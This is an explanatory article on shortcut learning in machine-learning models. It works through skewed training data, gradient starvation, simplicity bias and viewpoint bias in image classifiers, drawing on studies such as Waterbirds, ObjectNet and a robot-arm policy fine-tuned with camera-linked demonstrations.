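# Shortcut learning and viewpoint bias in models fine-tuned on skewed image and text data

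## What a shortcut is and how skewed data create one

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to learn a rule that works only because some cue happens to accompany the right answer in its training data. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case with a robot arm. A policy is a model that chooses a robot's actions. The researchers fine-tuned π0, a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate and 20 of putting a snack bag on it. Both bags were always on the table, but the camera was on the left in every tissue-bag demonstration and on the right in every snack-bag demonstration. When the researchers then gave the model the instruction for one task with the camera view from the other, the arm carried out the task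 that matched the view.

All 40 demonstrations were correct, but together they fitted two rules equally well: "follow the instruction" and "do the task that goes with this camera". The arm's behaviour matched the camera rule, though not always. In a similar setup, the model still had a success rate of 0.2 on the swapped pairings, and human reviewers gave its trials an average score of 0.6, on a scale from 0 (no sign of the camera rule) to 1 (a clear case of it).

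### Fine-tuning and the averaged loss

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and produces text. Many VLMs connect an image encoder, a network that turns pixels into numerical features, to an existing language model, and learn a mapping between the two during training. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) lists this as one of four overlapping ways to build a VLM, and it often takes less compute than training both parts from scratch. π0 combines a VLM with an added component that outputs movements.

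Developers usually adapt a pretrained VLM to a new job by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they show it images and questions with given answers and train it to reproduce those answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The cross-entropy loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it. This loss is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over the training set. π0 uses a different loss because movements are not tokens, but that loss is also averaged over demonstrations. In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model instead samples its own answers, and training updates its parameters based on the reward for each answer.

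An average gives each kind of case a weight equal to its share. If 95% of the examples are of a common kind with mean loss A, and 5% are of a rare kind with mean loss B, then the quantity that training lowers is

L = 0.95 A + 0.05 B.

Suppose an adjustment of the parameters lowers A by 0.1 and raises B by 1. The first change subtracts 0.095 from the average loss and the second adds 0.05, so the average falls even though the adjustment harms each rare example ten times as much as it helps each common one. The average would rise only if the harm were more than 19 times the help. If developers average over all tokens pooled together, long answers count more than short ones, and the weights are shares of tokens rather than of examples. Developers can change the 0.95 and the 0.05 by reweighting, which multiplies the loss of chosen examples by a factor, or by resampling, which draws chosen examples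 more or less often.

A large enough network can often drive both A and B to zero, which minimizes the average without sacrificing the rare training cases. The problem then appears only on new examples.

### Shortcuts and memorised examples

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but breaks down under harder test conditions, such as those of the real world. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes appear elsewhere, its accuracy drops to chance, because it had learned to classify them by position.

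At least three rules solve the training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three also work on a test set drawn from the same source, so that test cannot distinguish them. People decide which rule is right, and they mean shape. Shape is therefore the *intended cue*, the information that determines the right answer in every case, but nothing in the training pictures indicates this.

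Shortcut learning differs from memorising, which is overfitting in the textbook sense. A model that has memorised its training examples gets those right but gets fresh examples from the same source wrong, so an ordinary held-out test reveals the fault. A model that relies on a shortcut passes that test and fails only when the source changes. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals new to it. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in part from a metal token visible on the scan, and to guess from that hospital's pneumonia rate. Testing it on fresh scans from the same hospitals would not have revealed this.

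The two faults can occur in the same network, though. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that networks often fit most of the data with a simple rule and memorise the exceptions. Once the exceptions are memorised, the training loss can reach zero, and training then no longer pushes the network to find a rule that covers them too.

### The formal statement

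Xing and colleagues put the idea in terms of two sets of factors. Call *u* everything about the input that determines the right output *y*, and *v* everything else. For the robot arm, *u* includes the instruction and the positions of the objects, and *v* includes the camera. The right output depends on *u* alone:

P(y | u, v) = P(y | u).

A model has learned a shortcut when its own prediction does not obey this equation, that is, when the prediction changes with *v* while *u* stays fixed. The opening for a shortcut comes from the training data, when *u* and *v* are dependent there:

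P(u, v) ≠ P(u) P(v).

In the arm's training set, half of the demonstrations carried the snack-bag instruction and half came from the left camera. If the two had been independent, a quarter of the demonstrations would have combined them, but none did. One could infer the instruction from the camera alone, and the movement from the instruction, so the camera predicted the movement even though it had no influence on which movement was correct. Such a link is usually called a spurious correlation.

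Whether a factor belongs to *u* or *v* depends on the task. Camera position does not affect which bag the arm should lift, but it does affect the answer to "what is on the left of the picture?", so a model that ignored viewpoint entirely would get that question wrong.

The correlation between cue and answer may also be perfect or only strong. In the robot case it was perfect, so the training loss could not favour one rule over the other. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a taxonomy of the field, explicitly includes this case because an earlier formal definition leaves it out. More often, the training set contains a few examples in which the cue and the answer do not match.

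### Aligned and conflicting examples

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, call an example *aligned* if the shortcut gives the right answer on it and *conflicting* if the shortcut gives the wrong one. A model that uses only the shortcut would score 95% on a test set of 950 aligned and 50 conflicting examples.

| Group | Examples | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
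| Aligned | 950 | 950 | 100% |
| Conflicting | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The model's average accuracy is 95%, but its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group it handles worst, is 0%. A second model that used the intended cue and scored 94% on both groups would rank lower on any leaderboard based on average accuracy.

Real networks can produce results close to those in the table. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appeared against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in the resulting dataset, Waterbirds, show a waterbird on land. The researchers fine-tuned a standard image classifier on it. After one pass through the data, the classifier's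 test accuracy was 93.8% on average, with the test groups weighted as in training, and 6.7% on the worst group. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, including the rare ones, and its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. This fits the account by Bayat and colleagues, since the classifier had fitted the exceptions but what it learned from them carried over only partly to new ones.

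Worst-group accuracy depends on someone defining the groups, so it will not reveal a cue that nobody thought of. Estimates for rare groups are also noisy. With 50 examples and a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, which is why Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in their validation and test sets. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets for *Change is Hard* and report that improving worst-group accuracy can worsen other measures, such as worst-case precision. The metric is still in use. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) relates the design choices of 194 models to their worst-group performance.

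### Viewpoint, task and answer skew

Training sets for VLMs can be lopsided in several ways at once, and three of them matter here.

In *viewpoint skew*, a few camera positions or directions supply most of the images. This can create a shortcut when the most common views also tend to appear with particular answers. The robot arm's data are an extreme example of viewpoint skew, since all the images came from two cameras. If both cameras had filmed both tasks equally often, the data would have had just as few viewpoints, but the camera would have carried no information about the instruction.

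*Task skew* means that easy question types far outnumber those that need reasoning. For example, a driving dataset might have 900 questions that ask whether a pedestrian is in view and 100 that ask whether the car must stop for one. The rule "yes if there is a pedestrian" gives the right answer to all 900, and to those of the 100 in which the pedestrian is stepping into the road. It gives the wrong answer when the pedestrian is standing behind a barrier, but if there are 20 such questions, the rule still scores 98% overall.

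*Answer skew* means that one can often guess the answer from its frequency or from the wording. In MultiNLI, a text dataset, the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the sentence being judged, and in such data the contradicting sentences tend to contain words like "never" and "nothing", so a model can do well by spotting negations. Of the 206,175 training examples in the version that Sagawa and colleagues used, only 1,521 most plainly conflict with this shortcut, because the judged sentence contains a negation but does follow from the other. For VLMs, a *blind test* checks for answer skew by measuring how many questions the model still gets right without the images.

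When viewpoint, task and answer are all skewed, some combinations of the three become very rare, and these are called *tail groups*. For example, if side cameras supply a tenth of the images, reasoning questions make up a tenth of the questions and "no" is a tenth of the answers, and if these are independent, then one example in a thousand combines all three. A fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples would contain about ten of them.

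*View-biased overfitting* can result from viewpoint skew when the model learns patterns specific to the dominant viewpoint and so loses accuracy when the viewpoint changes. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term, and "overfitting" is a little misleading because the model may still do well on new images from the usual viewpoint.

### Why rarity alone is not a shortcut

A model can fail on a rare case simply because it has seen too few examples. Suppose 2% of the images come from an overhead camera, and the right answers are distributed the same way in those images as in the rest. The viewpoint then gives no hint of the answer. If accuracy on the overhead images is low, it is probably because objects look unfamiliar from above, and more overhead images should help. But if nearly all the overhead images in training have the answer "no", adding more like them would only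 strengthen the viewpoint as a cue for "no".

Yang and colleagues make the separation exact. They describe an input by its core features *c*, which bear on the label *y*, and an attribute *a*, such as the background, and factor the prediction by Bayes' theorem:

P(y | c, a) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y).

The first factor is the evidence from the core features. The second is how often the attribute occurs with this label divided by how often it occurs overall, given the same core features. A spurious correlation pushes this ratio well above 1 for the label that the attribute accompanies. The third is the frequency of the label, which causes separate errors when some labels are scarce. An attribute may also be rare compared with other attributes, which lowers the model's confidence wherever it appears, or be missing from the training data. Of these problems, only the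 spurious correlation is a shortcut opportunity in the sense used here.

Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance seldom occur separately in real data. Yang and colleagues find all three in Waterbirds. They list MultiNLI under attribute imbalance only, although Sagawa and colleagues had chosen it as a case of spurious correlation.

A model's errors offer some evidence of whether it lacks data or was misled by a cue. A lack of data should produce scattered errors, whereas a misleading cue should produce errors in the direction of the cue, as when the arm reached for the bag that went with the camera. This check doesn't work when there are only two possible answers, because each example can be wrong in only one way, but accuracy far below chance can be used instead. Guessing would classify about half of the waterbirds on land correctly, so the 6.7% accuracy after one pass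 points to something that misled the classifier. The background may not be the only cause, since landbirds are also much the more common label.

A correlation in the data also doesn't determine by itself whether a model learns a shortcut. Nam and colleagues trained networks on digits whose colour correlated with their identity. This severely impaired the networks' ability to read digits but barely affected their ability to name colours. Because the correlation was the same in both directions, they attribute the difference to colour being easier to learn.

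## Why training settles on the easier cue

Nam and colleagues' experiments with coloured digits suggest that a network favours whichever of two correlated cues is easier to learn. Why a cue is easy to learn is a separate problem from why training often stops once the network has found it. A model with only two weights illustrates much of both problems.

### A worked example with two cues

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability. Let the right answer *y* be +1 or −1. The intended cue *x*_c always equals *y*. The shortcut *x*_s is three times as large but less reliable: it equals 3*y* in 95% of the examples and −3*y* in the other 5%. The model's output is

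f = w_s x_s + w_c x_c,

and the probability that it gives to the wrong answer is p = 1 / (1 + e^(yf)). The gradient measures how fast the average loss changes as a weight changes. For the cross-entropy loss, its size is the average of p·y·x over the examples, and each training step moves the weight in proportion to it.

With both weights at zero, p is 0.5 for every example. The average of y·x_s is 3 × 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 2.7, so the shortcut's gradient is 1.35, compared with 0.5 for the intended cue. The model then multiplies the shortcut's weight by an input of size 3, so the shortcut's contribution to the output initially grows at a rate of 3 × 1.35 = 4.05. This is 8.1 times the intended cue's rate of 0.5. The shortcut's larger scale contributes a factor of 9 (3 × 3) to this ratio, and its lower reliability contributes a factor of 0.9. Multiplying the loss of the conflicting examples by 19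 would reduce the shortcut's initial gradient to zero.

After one step, the model is right on every aligned example and wrong on every conflicting one. With a step size of 0.1, the shortcut's weight keeps rising for about 50 steps, to 0.80. By then the average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.14, but the model still gets every conflicting example wrong. The shortcut's weight then slowly falls while the intended cue's weight keeps growing, and after roughly 230 steps the model gets every example right. Stopping at step 100 would give a model with 95% accuracy overall and 0% on the conflicting examples.

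Training moves toward the maximum-margin classifier. An example's margin is y·f, which is w_c + 3w_s for aligned examples and w_c − 3w_s for conflicting ones. Among all weights with w_s² + w_c² = 1, the maximum-margin classifier is the one whose smallest margin is largest. A positive w_s lowers the margin on the conflicting examples and a negative w_s lowers it on the aligned ones, so the best choice is w_s = 0 and w_c = 1. Training brings the ratio w_s/w_c toward 0, but the shortcut's weight w_s levels off near 0.49 while the intended cue's weight w_c grows without limit, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. How much the model relies on the shortcut relative to the intended cue therefore depends, in this example, on how long it trains.

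That conclusion depends on the geometry of the data. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, 2020) start from the same arrangement of points and ask why real classifiers still rely on such cues. They combined high-dimensional features of handwritten digits with a two-valued "background" and fitted a maximum-margin classifier. The stronger the correlation between background and label in training, the lower the classifier's accuracy when they reversed the correlation at test time. With that many dimensions, a classifier can use the background for most images and fit the few conflicting ones through other features. Even unlimited training would not have helped here, because it converges to the maximum-margin classifier.

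### If the intended cue is noisy

More training also fails when the model receives only a noisy version of the intended cue, for instance because the image is blurred or some labels are wrong. Suppose that the intended cue is right 90% of the time and that its errors are independent of the shortcut's. When the two disagree, the shortcut is right with probability

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.68.

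The best classifier for the training distribution would now follow the shortcut whenever the two cues disagree. Logistic regression converges to this classifier at finite weights. If the intended cue were right 99% of the time, the best classifier would follow that cue instead, but would still give the shortcut some weight. Nagarajan and colleagues exclude noisy intended cues from their analysis because, when the shortcut adds information, a classifier's reliance on it needs no further explanation.

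### Gradient starvation

In the worked example, p scales what each example adds to the gradient. Once the shortcut has made the model confident about an aligned example, p is close to zero, and the example hardly moves any weight, including the intended cue's. The aligned examples' contribution to the intended cue's gradient falls from 0.475 at the start to about 0.042 when the shortcut's weight peaks. Without the shortcut, the intended cue's weight would have needed about 70 steps to reach the value it reaches here after 230.

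*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for a case in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general account, in which features differ in strength. If s₁ is the strength of the stronger feature and z₂* is the trained network's response to the weaker one, starvation means that

dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0,

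so strengthening the first feature reduces what the network learns about the second. The paper proves this for a simplified, linearised network that sorts examples into two classes using two coupled features.

Its simplest experiment uses two classes of points in a plane, with a curve as their natural boundary. A small network learned the curve when no straight line could separate the classes. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal position. Neither longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), a different optimiser nor a different architecture made it learn the curve. The two-weight model recovered because its conflicting examples kept producing gradients. Here the straight boundary classified every training point correctly, so no such examples were left.

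The paper's results on images are harder to interpret. In one test, the network had to tell low digits from high ones, and colour agreed with the label in 85% of the training examples on average. With ordinary training, accuracy was 23.7% on a test set where colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. However, the researchers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the examples, so the digit's shape agreed with the label only 75% of the time, and the best classifier for the training data would also have followed colour when the two disagreed.

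The test on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, avoids that problem because the photographs show the hair colour that the network has to name. Blond men made up only 1,387 of about 162,000 training images. An ordinarily trained network scored 94.6% on average and 40.4% on the worst group. The researchers then added a penalty on the network's outputs, which limits how confident it can become on the easy examples. The average fell to 91.6%, while the worst group's score rose to 83.2%. We would expect this if starvation were the cause, but the researchers tuned the penalty separately for each class, so part of the gain could come from treating the two classes differently.

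### Simplicity bias

Besides scale and frequency, the shape of the boundary a cue requires affects how easy the cue is to learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to make the best use of that cue. A cue that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a cue along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules first. Researchers had mostly treated it as a virtue, since simple rules often generalise well.

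Shah and colleagues built 50-dimensional data in which one coordinate separated the classes at a single threshold and each of the other 49 split them into five bands. Any single coordinate was enough to classify every example. After training, the researchers scrambled all 49 banded coordinates, and the networks' predictions did not change. When they scrambled the simple coordinate instead, the networks did no better than guessing. When the simple coordinate was left out of training, the same kind of network learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy.

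In one experiment, each image showed a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks classified these images perfectly but relied only on the digit. When trained on the photographs alone, one of the four still reached 95.4% accuracy.

In the version most relevant to skewed data, the simple coordinate could give at most 95% accuracy, while the banded coordinates, now with seven bands each, could give 100%. The networks still used only the simple coordinate and scored about 95% on new examples. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions, as Bayat and colleagues describe, without learning the bands. The exceptions eventually corrected the two-weight model, but they did not correct these networks, even in an extensive search over training settings.

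How far this extends to natural images is less certain. Shah and colleagues offer the wider claim only as a conjecture. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such demonstrations use partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply a rigorous definition, but for networks with a single hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can do harm even without a shortcut and with balanced data, if one group of examples is more complex for the model than another.

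### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that people tend to conflate when they call a cue "easy". *Predictivity* is how reliably the cue indicates the training labels, and *availability* is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the worked example, the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.95 and the intended cue has a predictivity of 1, but the factor of 3 makes the shortcut more available.

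The researchers generated data from two hidden quantities, one for each cue, and set each cue's predictivity and availability independently. They made a cue more available by amplifying it, and less available by passing it through layers of a random network, which the model then had to undo. They defined *shortcut bias* as the difference between a trained model's reliance on the shortcut and that of the statistically best classifier. The comparison is needed because, with noisy cues, even the best classifier may make some use of the shortcut.

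When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. Linear models showed relatively little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced it, and deeper networks had more. This fits the worked example, where the model is linear and the shortcut's scale affected how fast it learned but not where it ended up.

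In a test with images, the two cues were the colours of a circle and a square, and availability was the area each covered. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the circle as its relative size grew. At a size ratio of four, it was biased towards the circle even when the square was more predictive. Hermann and colleagues suggest this may be why networks often classify by background, which usually fills more of the picture than the object does. A camera viewpoint affects nearly every pixel, so by the same reasoning it should be highly available, though they did not test this.

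On real data, a shortcut's availability is harder to separate from its correlation with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of availability rises with that correlation. The measure can also miss a shortcut if the network learns another one first. In Waterbirds, the large number of landbirds acted as this other shortcut.

### Numbers planted in images and captions

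*Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Bleeker, Hendriksen et al., 2024) tested the same preference in models that match images with text. In contrastive training, the method it used, a model receives a batch of images and captions and learns to give matching pairs similar representations. These models produce no text, but many VLMs take their image encoder from one. The researchers gave every training image its own number, pasted it onto the picture as a row of handwritten digits, and added it to the end of the image's captions. The picture and the description were otherwise intact, but a model could now match them using only the number.

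They fine-tuned CLIP, a large pretrained model, and trained the much smaller VSE++ from scratch. When the test pairs also included numbers, both models matched them perfectly. The table shows the share of images for which each model ranked a correct caption first when the test pairs had no numbers.

| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 86.9% | 57.2% |
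| CLIP, MS-COCO | 63.8% | 13.6% |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 52.6% | 0.1% |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 42.2% | 0.0% |

VSE++ had learned almost nothing about what the pictures showed, and CLIP ended up worse than before fine-tuning. Performance fell further when the numbers had more bits and so identified a pair uniquely within a batch more often. When the researchers put numbers only on the images or only in the captions, CLIP's scores did not drop and VSE++'s dropped slightly at most, so the digits were not simply getting in the way. Two methods for reducing shortcut learning recovered only part of the lost performance.

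The planted number was right for every training pair, so no conflicting examples pushed the models back towards the content of the pictures. Real fine-tuning data usually contain some conflicting examples.

### When more skew helped

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, report a case in which a few conflicting examples were enough and a stronger correlation between shortcut and label made success more likely. They trained very small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to tell whether the sum of a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even, and the researchers varied the share of training examples in which this gave the right answer. They counted a run as successful if the network at some point correctly classified all 2,048 test examples, for which the shortcut was always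 wrong. Each figure below is the share of 30 runs that succeeded.

| Network | 50% aligned | 70% aligned | 90% aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang attribute the gain to *shortcut saturation*. With 90% aligned examples, the network quickly learns the shortcut, the loss on those examples falls almost to zero, and their gradients vanish. The network still gets the conflicting examples wrong, so they keep producing large gradients. At the end of training, their gradient was about 9 times as large as that of the aligned examples in the one-layer, one-head network, and about 17 times as large in the two-layer, two-head network. In the larger network, these gradients seem to reorganise the attention heads until the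 heads compute the sum's parity.

This is the same process as gradient starvation, but the focus here is on the examples that still have gradients. In the worked example, when the shortcut's weight peaks, the intended cue's gradient has shrunk to about a sixth of its initial size, but half of what is left comes from the 5% of examples that conflict with the shortcut. Whether saturation helps therefore depends on how the network fits those examples. It may learn the intended rule, as Chou and Hoang's larger networks often did, or memorise the exceptions, as the networks of Shah and colleagues seem to have done.

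There are good reasons not to expect the benefit in ordinary fine-tuning. At 50% aligned, the largest number carries no information about the answer, so networks that fail there have not learned parity at all. Parity is unusually hard to learn because a network that uses only four of the five numbers does no better than chance. Bird shapes and road scenes offer many partial clues, so models should have far less trouble learning them from balanced data. The training sets also held 16,384 examples, so even at 90% aligned, about 1,600 conflicted with the easier cue. Waterbirds has only 56 waterbirds on land, few enough for a network to memorise.

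The effect varied even among the toy tasks. When Chou and Hoang used numbers from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head network succeeded in all ten runs at every setting, including the balanced one. When the task was to give the sum's remainder after division by 3, with the largest number's remainder as the shortcut, a one-layer network did best. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 runs reached 100% in the most favourable setting, but 15 of those 21 later fell back almost to the shortcut's level. The researchers did not test reweighting or resampling, and they describe their evidence for the mechanism as correlational.

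### Starting from a pretrained model

The two-weight model and the small transformers had learned neither cue when training began. A model being fine-tuned may already represent both, which can change which one is easier. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks were trained on images with two equally predictive features. The networks typically came to represent the feature that a linear classifier could read best from the network before training. In fine-tuning, the starting network has already been pretrained. It may represent objects and their positions in a form that is easy to use, which would make the intended cue more available than it is to a network trained from scratch. Pretraining may also have made the camera angle more available.

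If the model represents both cues but has not yet connected either to the new answers, both weights start at zero, as in the worked example, with scales that pretraining has set. The result is different if the model already uses the intended cue for the task. Suppose that training starts at w_c = 4 and w_s = 0. The model then gives every right answer a probability of 98.2%, and the small remaining errors produce little gradient for the shortcut. The shortcut's weight still grows, but the probability of the right answer on conflicting examples never falls below about 95%.

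This protection depends on the conflicting examples. If the shortcut is right in every training example, its weight keeps growing, and after about 8,000 steps of size 0.1 it outweighs the intended cue. Starting from zero weights, the shortcut would outweigh the intended cue at the first step. The results of Bleeker and colleagues follow the same pattern. Their shortcut had no exceptions, and CLIP lost much of its earlier ability but kept more than VSE++ did. The comparison is only suggestive, because CLIP is also a larger model with a different design. A cleaner test would train the same network on the same skewed data twice, once from pretrained weights and once from scratch.

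## Viewpoint bias in image classifiers

People tend to photograph a chair upright, from the front or side, and in the middle of the frame, and few share a photograph of one lying on its side. Image datasets reflect such habits, including ImageNet, the collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories on which most of the classifiers below were trained. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) point out in *ObjectNet* that large datasets draw on sites such as Flickr, which hold pictures that someone wanted to share.

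If almost every chair in the training set is upright, a classifier only has to learn what an upright chair looks like, such as a flat surface above four vertical lines. It may fail on other views because the training set does not cover them. If categories also differ in their usual views, with most plates seen from above and most chairs from the side, the classifier could treat a view from above as evidence for "plate". A drop in accuracy on unusual views does not show which of these problems caused it.

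### Rendered objects in unusual poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used computer graphics to vary an object's pose while keeping everything else fixed. They rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects that ImageNet covers, such as a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light, against a plain background. In ordinary views, the classifier Inception-v3 named 83% of the renders correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet's test photographs, so the artificial look of the images was not the main obstacle. When the researchers chose rotations and positions at random, Inception-v3 was right in only 3.09% of poses for the median object.

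That figure overstates the effect of rotation, because the random poses also varied the object's distance from the camera, and most of the correct answers were for objects close to the camera. In a more informative test, the researchers started from poses that the network had classified correctly and changed one quantity at a time to random values. Turning the object about its vertical axis made the network fail in 69% of cases, and tipping it forwards or sideways did so in more than 80%. Changing only the distance made it fail in 81%.

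The median object received 240 different wrong labels, even counting only mistakes that the network made with at least 70% confidence. This looks more like a lack of viewpoint coverage in the training data than a learned link between a viewpoint and one particular category. The network misclassified ball-like objects far less often, as they look much the same from every side.

Alcorn and colleagues also trained another classifier, AlexNet, on ImageNet plus misclassified poses of the 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same categories it was still 89.2%. AlexNet had learned how the 30 objects looked from many angles, but little of this carried over to other objects of the same kind.

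### ObjectNet

Barbu and colleagues wanted the same kind of control with real photographs. They paid crowdworkers to photograph household objects at home, following instructions in a phone app about which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The app drew a box with labelled faces over the camera image, and the worker lined the object up with it. The researchers chose at random from four kinds of room, 50 rotations and three camera angles (from above, at 45 degrees and from the side). Workers could match a requested rotation to within about 20 degrees. Of the 95,824 photographs, 50,000 passed the checks.

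ObjectNet is only a test set, and its licence forbids training on it. Of its 313 categories, 113 also occur in ImageNet. Six classifiers published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet's photographs of these shared categories than on ImageNet's. The newer classifiers did better on both sets, but the gap did not close.

### How much of the drop is due to viewpoint?

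ObjectNet changed the room, the object's rotation and the camera angle together, and used phone pictures taken on request instead of photographs that people had chosen to share. To separate the effects of the three controlled factors, Barbu and colleagues used one network, ResNet-152, to rank the settings of each factor from best to worst within every category, then averaged the rankings across categories. The best and worst settings differed by about 15 points for the room, 20 for the object's rotation and 15 for the camera angle.

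Ranking the settings by accuracy inflates these gaps. A category has about 164 photographs on average, or 55 for each camera angle. ResNet-152 was right on 29% of the images, which gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points for 55 photographs. The best and worst of three such estimates would differ by about 10 points on average even if the camera angle had no effect. For the four rooms, with 41 photographs each, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 15 points. Both gaps would be somewhat smaller after allowing for some categories being much easier than others, but chance could still account for much of the published gaps. The same problem affects the finding that using only the better settings brings accuracy most of the way back to ImageNet's level, since choosing the best settings after seeing the results raises the score even if the settings have no effect.

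Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, raised a different objection. ImageNet photographs usually show a single object, whereas many ObjectNet photographs show several, and a classifier gets no credit for naming an object other than the labelled one. Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 images from the shared categories and gave the classifiers only the contents of each box. This recovered 10 to 15 points of the published drop in accuracy. When he ran both the full and the cropped images with his own code, cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

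A substantial part of the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet came from clutter and the object's small size in the frame rather than from viewpoint. But a large gap remained after cropping, and Borji still considers ObjectNet a hard test. He also found many of the images difficult even for people, whereas Barbu and colleagues report a preliminary human accuracy of about 95%.

Image quality is harder to rule out because the workers used phones, often in poor indoor light, and the checkers rejected only clear failures. Barbu and colleagues argue that the controlled factors make ObjectNet difficult, citing how little fine-tuning helped. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet images per category, and its accuracy on the shared categories rose from 29% to 39%. Earlier work on 11 other datasets had found an average gain of about 37 points from the same number of images. With 64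 images per category, ResNet-152 reached only 50%. But retraining the last layer cannot change the features the rest of the network extracts. If blur or clutter degrades those features, the gain would also be small, so this test does not isolate the effect of viewpoint.

### Unseen combinations of category and viewpoint

Unlike these two projects, *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020) controlled which views of each category were in the original training data. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, passes small learned filters over an image and was the standard type of image classifier at the time. The researchers trained CNNs to name both an object's category and the viewpoint from which it appears.

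They arranged each dataset as a grid with a row for every category and a column for every viewpoint, so each cell held all images of one category from one viewpoint. They set aside one cell in each row and each column as a test set, then built a series of training sets from the remaining cells, each covering more of the grid than the last. Every training set had the same total number of images, so each cell supplied fewer as the number of cells grew. Each training set also used the same number of cells from every row and column, which made all categories equally common and all viewpoints equally common. The training sets therefore had no viewpoint skew in the usual sense and differed only in which categories were shown from which viewpoints.

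One of the datasets, iLab-2M, consists of photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. Madan and colleagues used 70,000 training images and six categories seen from six viewpoints, which makes 36 combinations. When training included 18 combinations, each supplied about 3,900 images and each viewpoint occurred with only three categories. Guessing the category from the viewpoint alone would then be right a third of the time, compared with a sixth if the two were independent. When training included all 30 available combinations, each supplied about 2,300 images and the same guess would be right a fifth of the time. Viewpoint remains somewhat informative even then, because each viewpoint is missing the category that the test pairs with it. A network that uses viewpoint as a cue for category is therefore pushed away from the right answer on every test image, but less strongly as training includes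 more combinations.

The second main dataset, *Biased-Cars*, shows five car models from five ranges of angles in rendered street scenes with varied lighting, backgrounds and clutter. Two other datasets use handwritten digits and vary the digit's position or size instead of the viewpoint.

On all four, accuracy on the unseen combinations rose substantially as the training set covered more of the grid, while accuracy on new images of the seen combinations fell somewhat. Accuracy here is the geometric mean of category accuracy and viewpoint accuracy, which is low if either one is low. Madan and colleagues give the results as curves and note that category and viewpoint accuracy did not always rise steadily when taken separately. Models trained on the less varied sets would have scored higher on an ordinary held-out test, because those sets were easier to fit.

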